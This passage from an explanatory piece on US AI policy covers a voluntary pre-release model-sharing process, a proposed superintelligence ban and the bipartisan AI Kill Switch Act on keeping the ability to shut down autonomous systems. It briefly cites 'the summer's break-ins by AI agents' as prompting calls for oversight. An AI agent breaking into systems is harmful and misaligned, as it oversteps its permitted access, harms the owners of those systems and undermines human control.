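American policy instead relies on companies' cooperation. By executive order, Trump has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models before release and set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before releasing them. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* dates this process to June 2026. A company could share every model it makes and still build superintelligence.

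The measures with support from both American parties are much narrower than a ban. In September, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills. One bipartisan proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their increasingly autonomous systems. It would apply after a company had built a dangerous system, whereas FLI's Statement asks that nobody build one.
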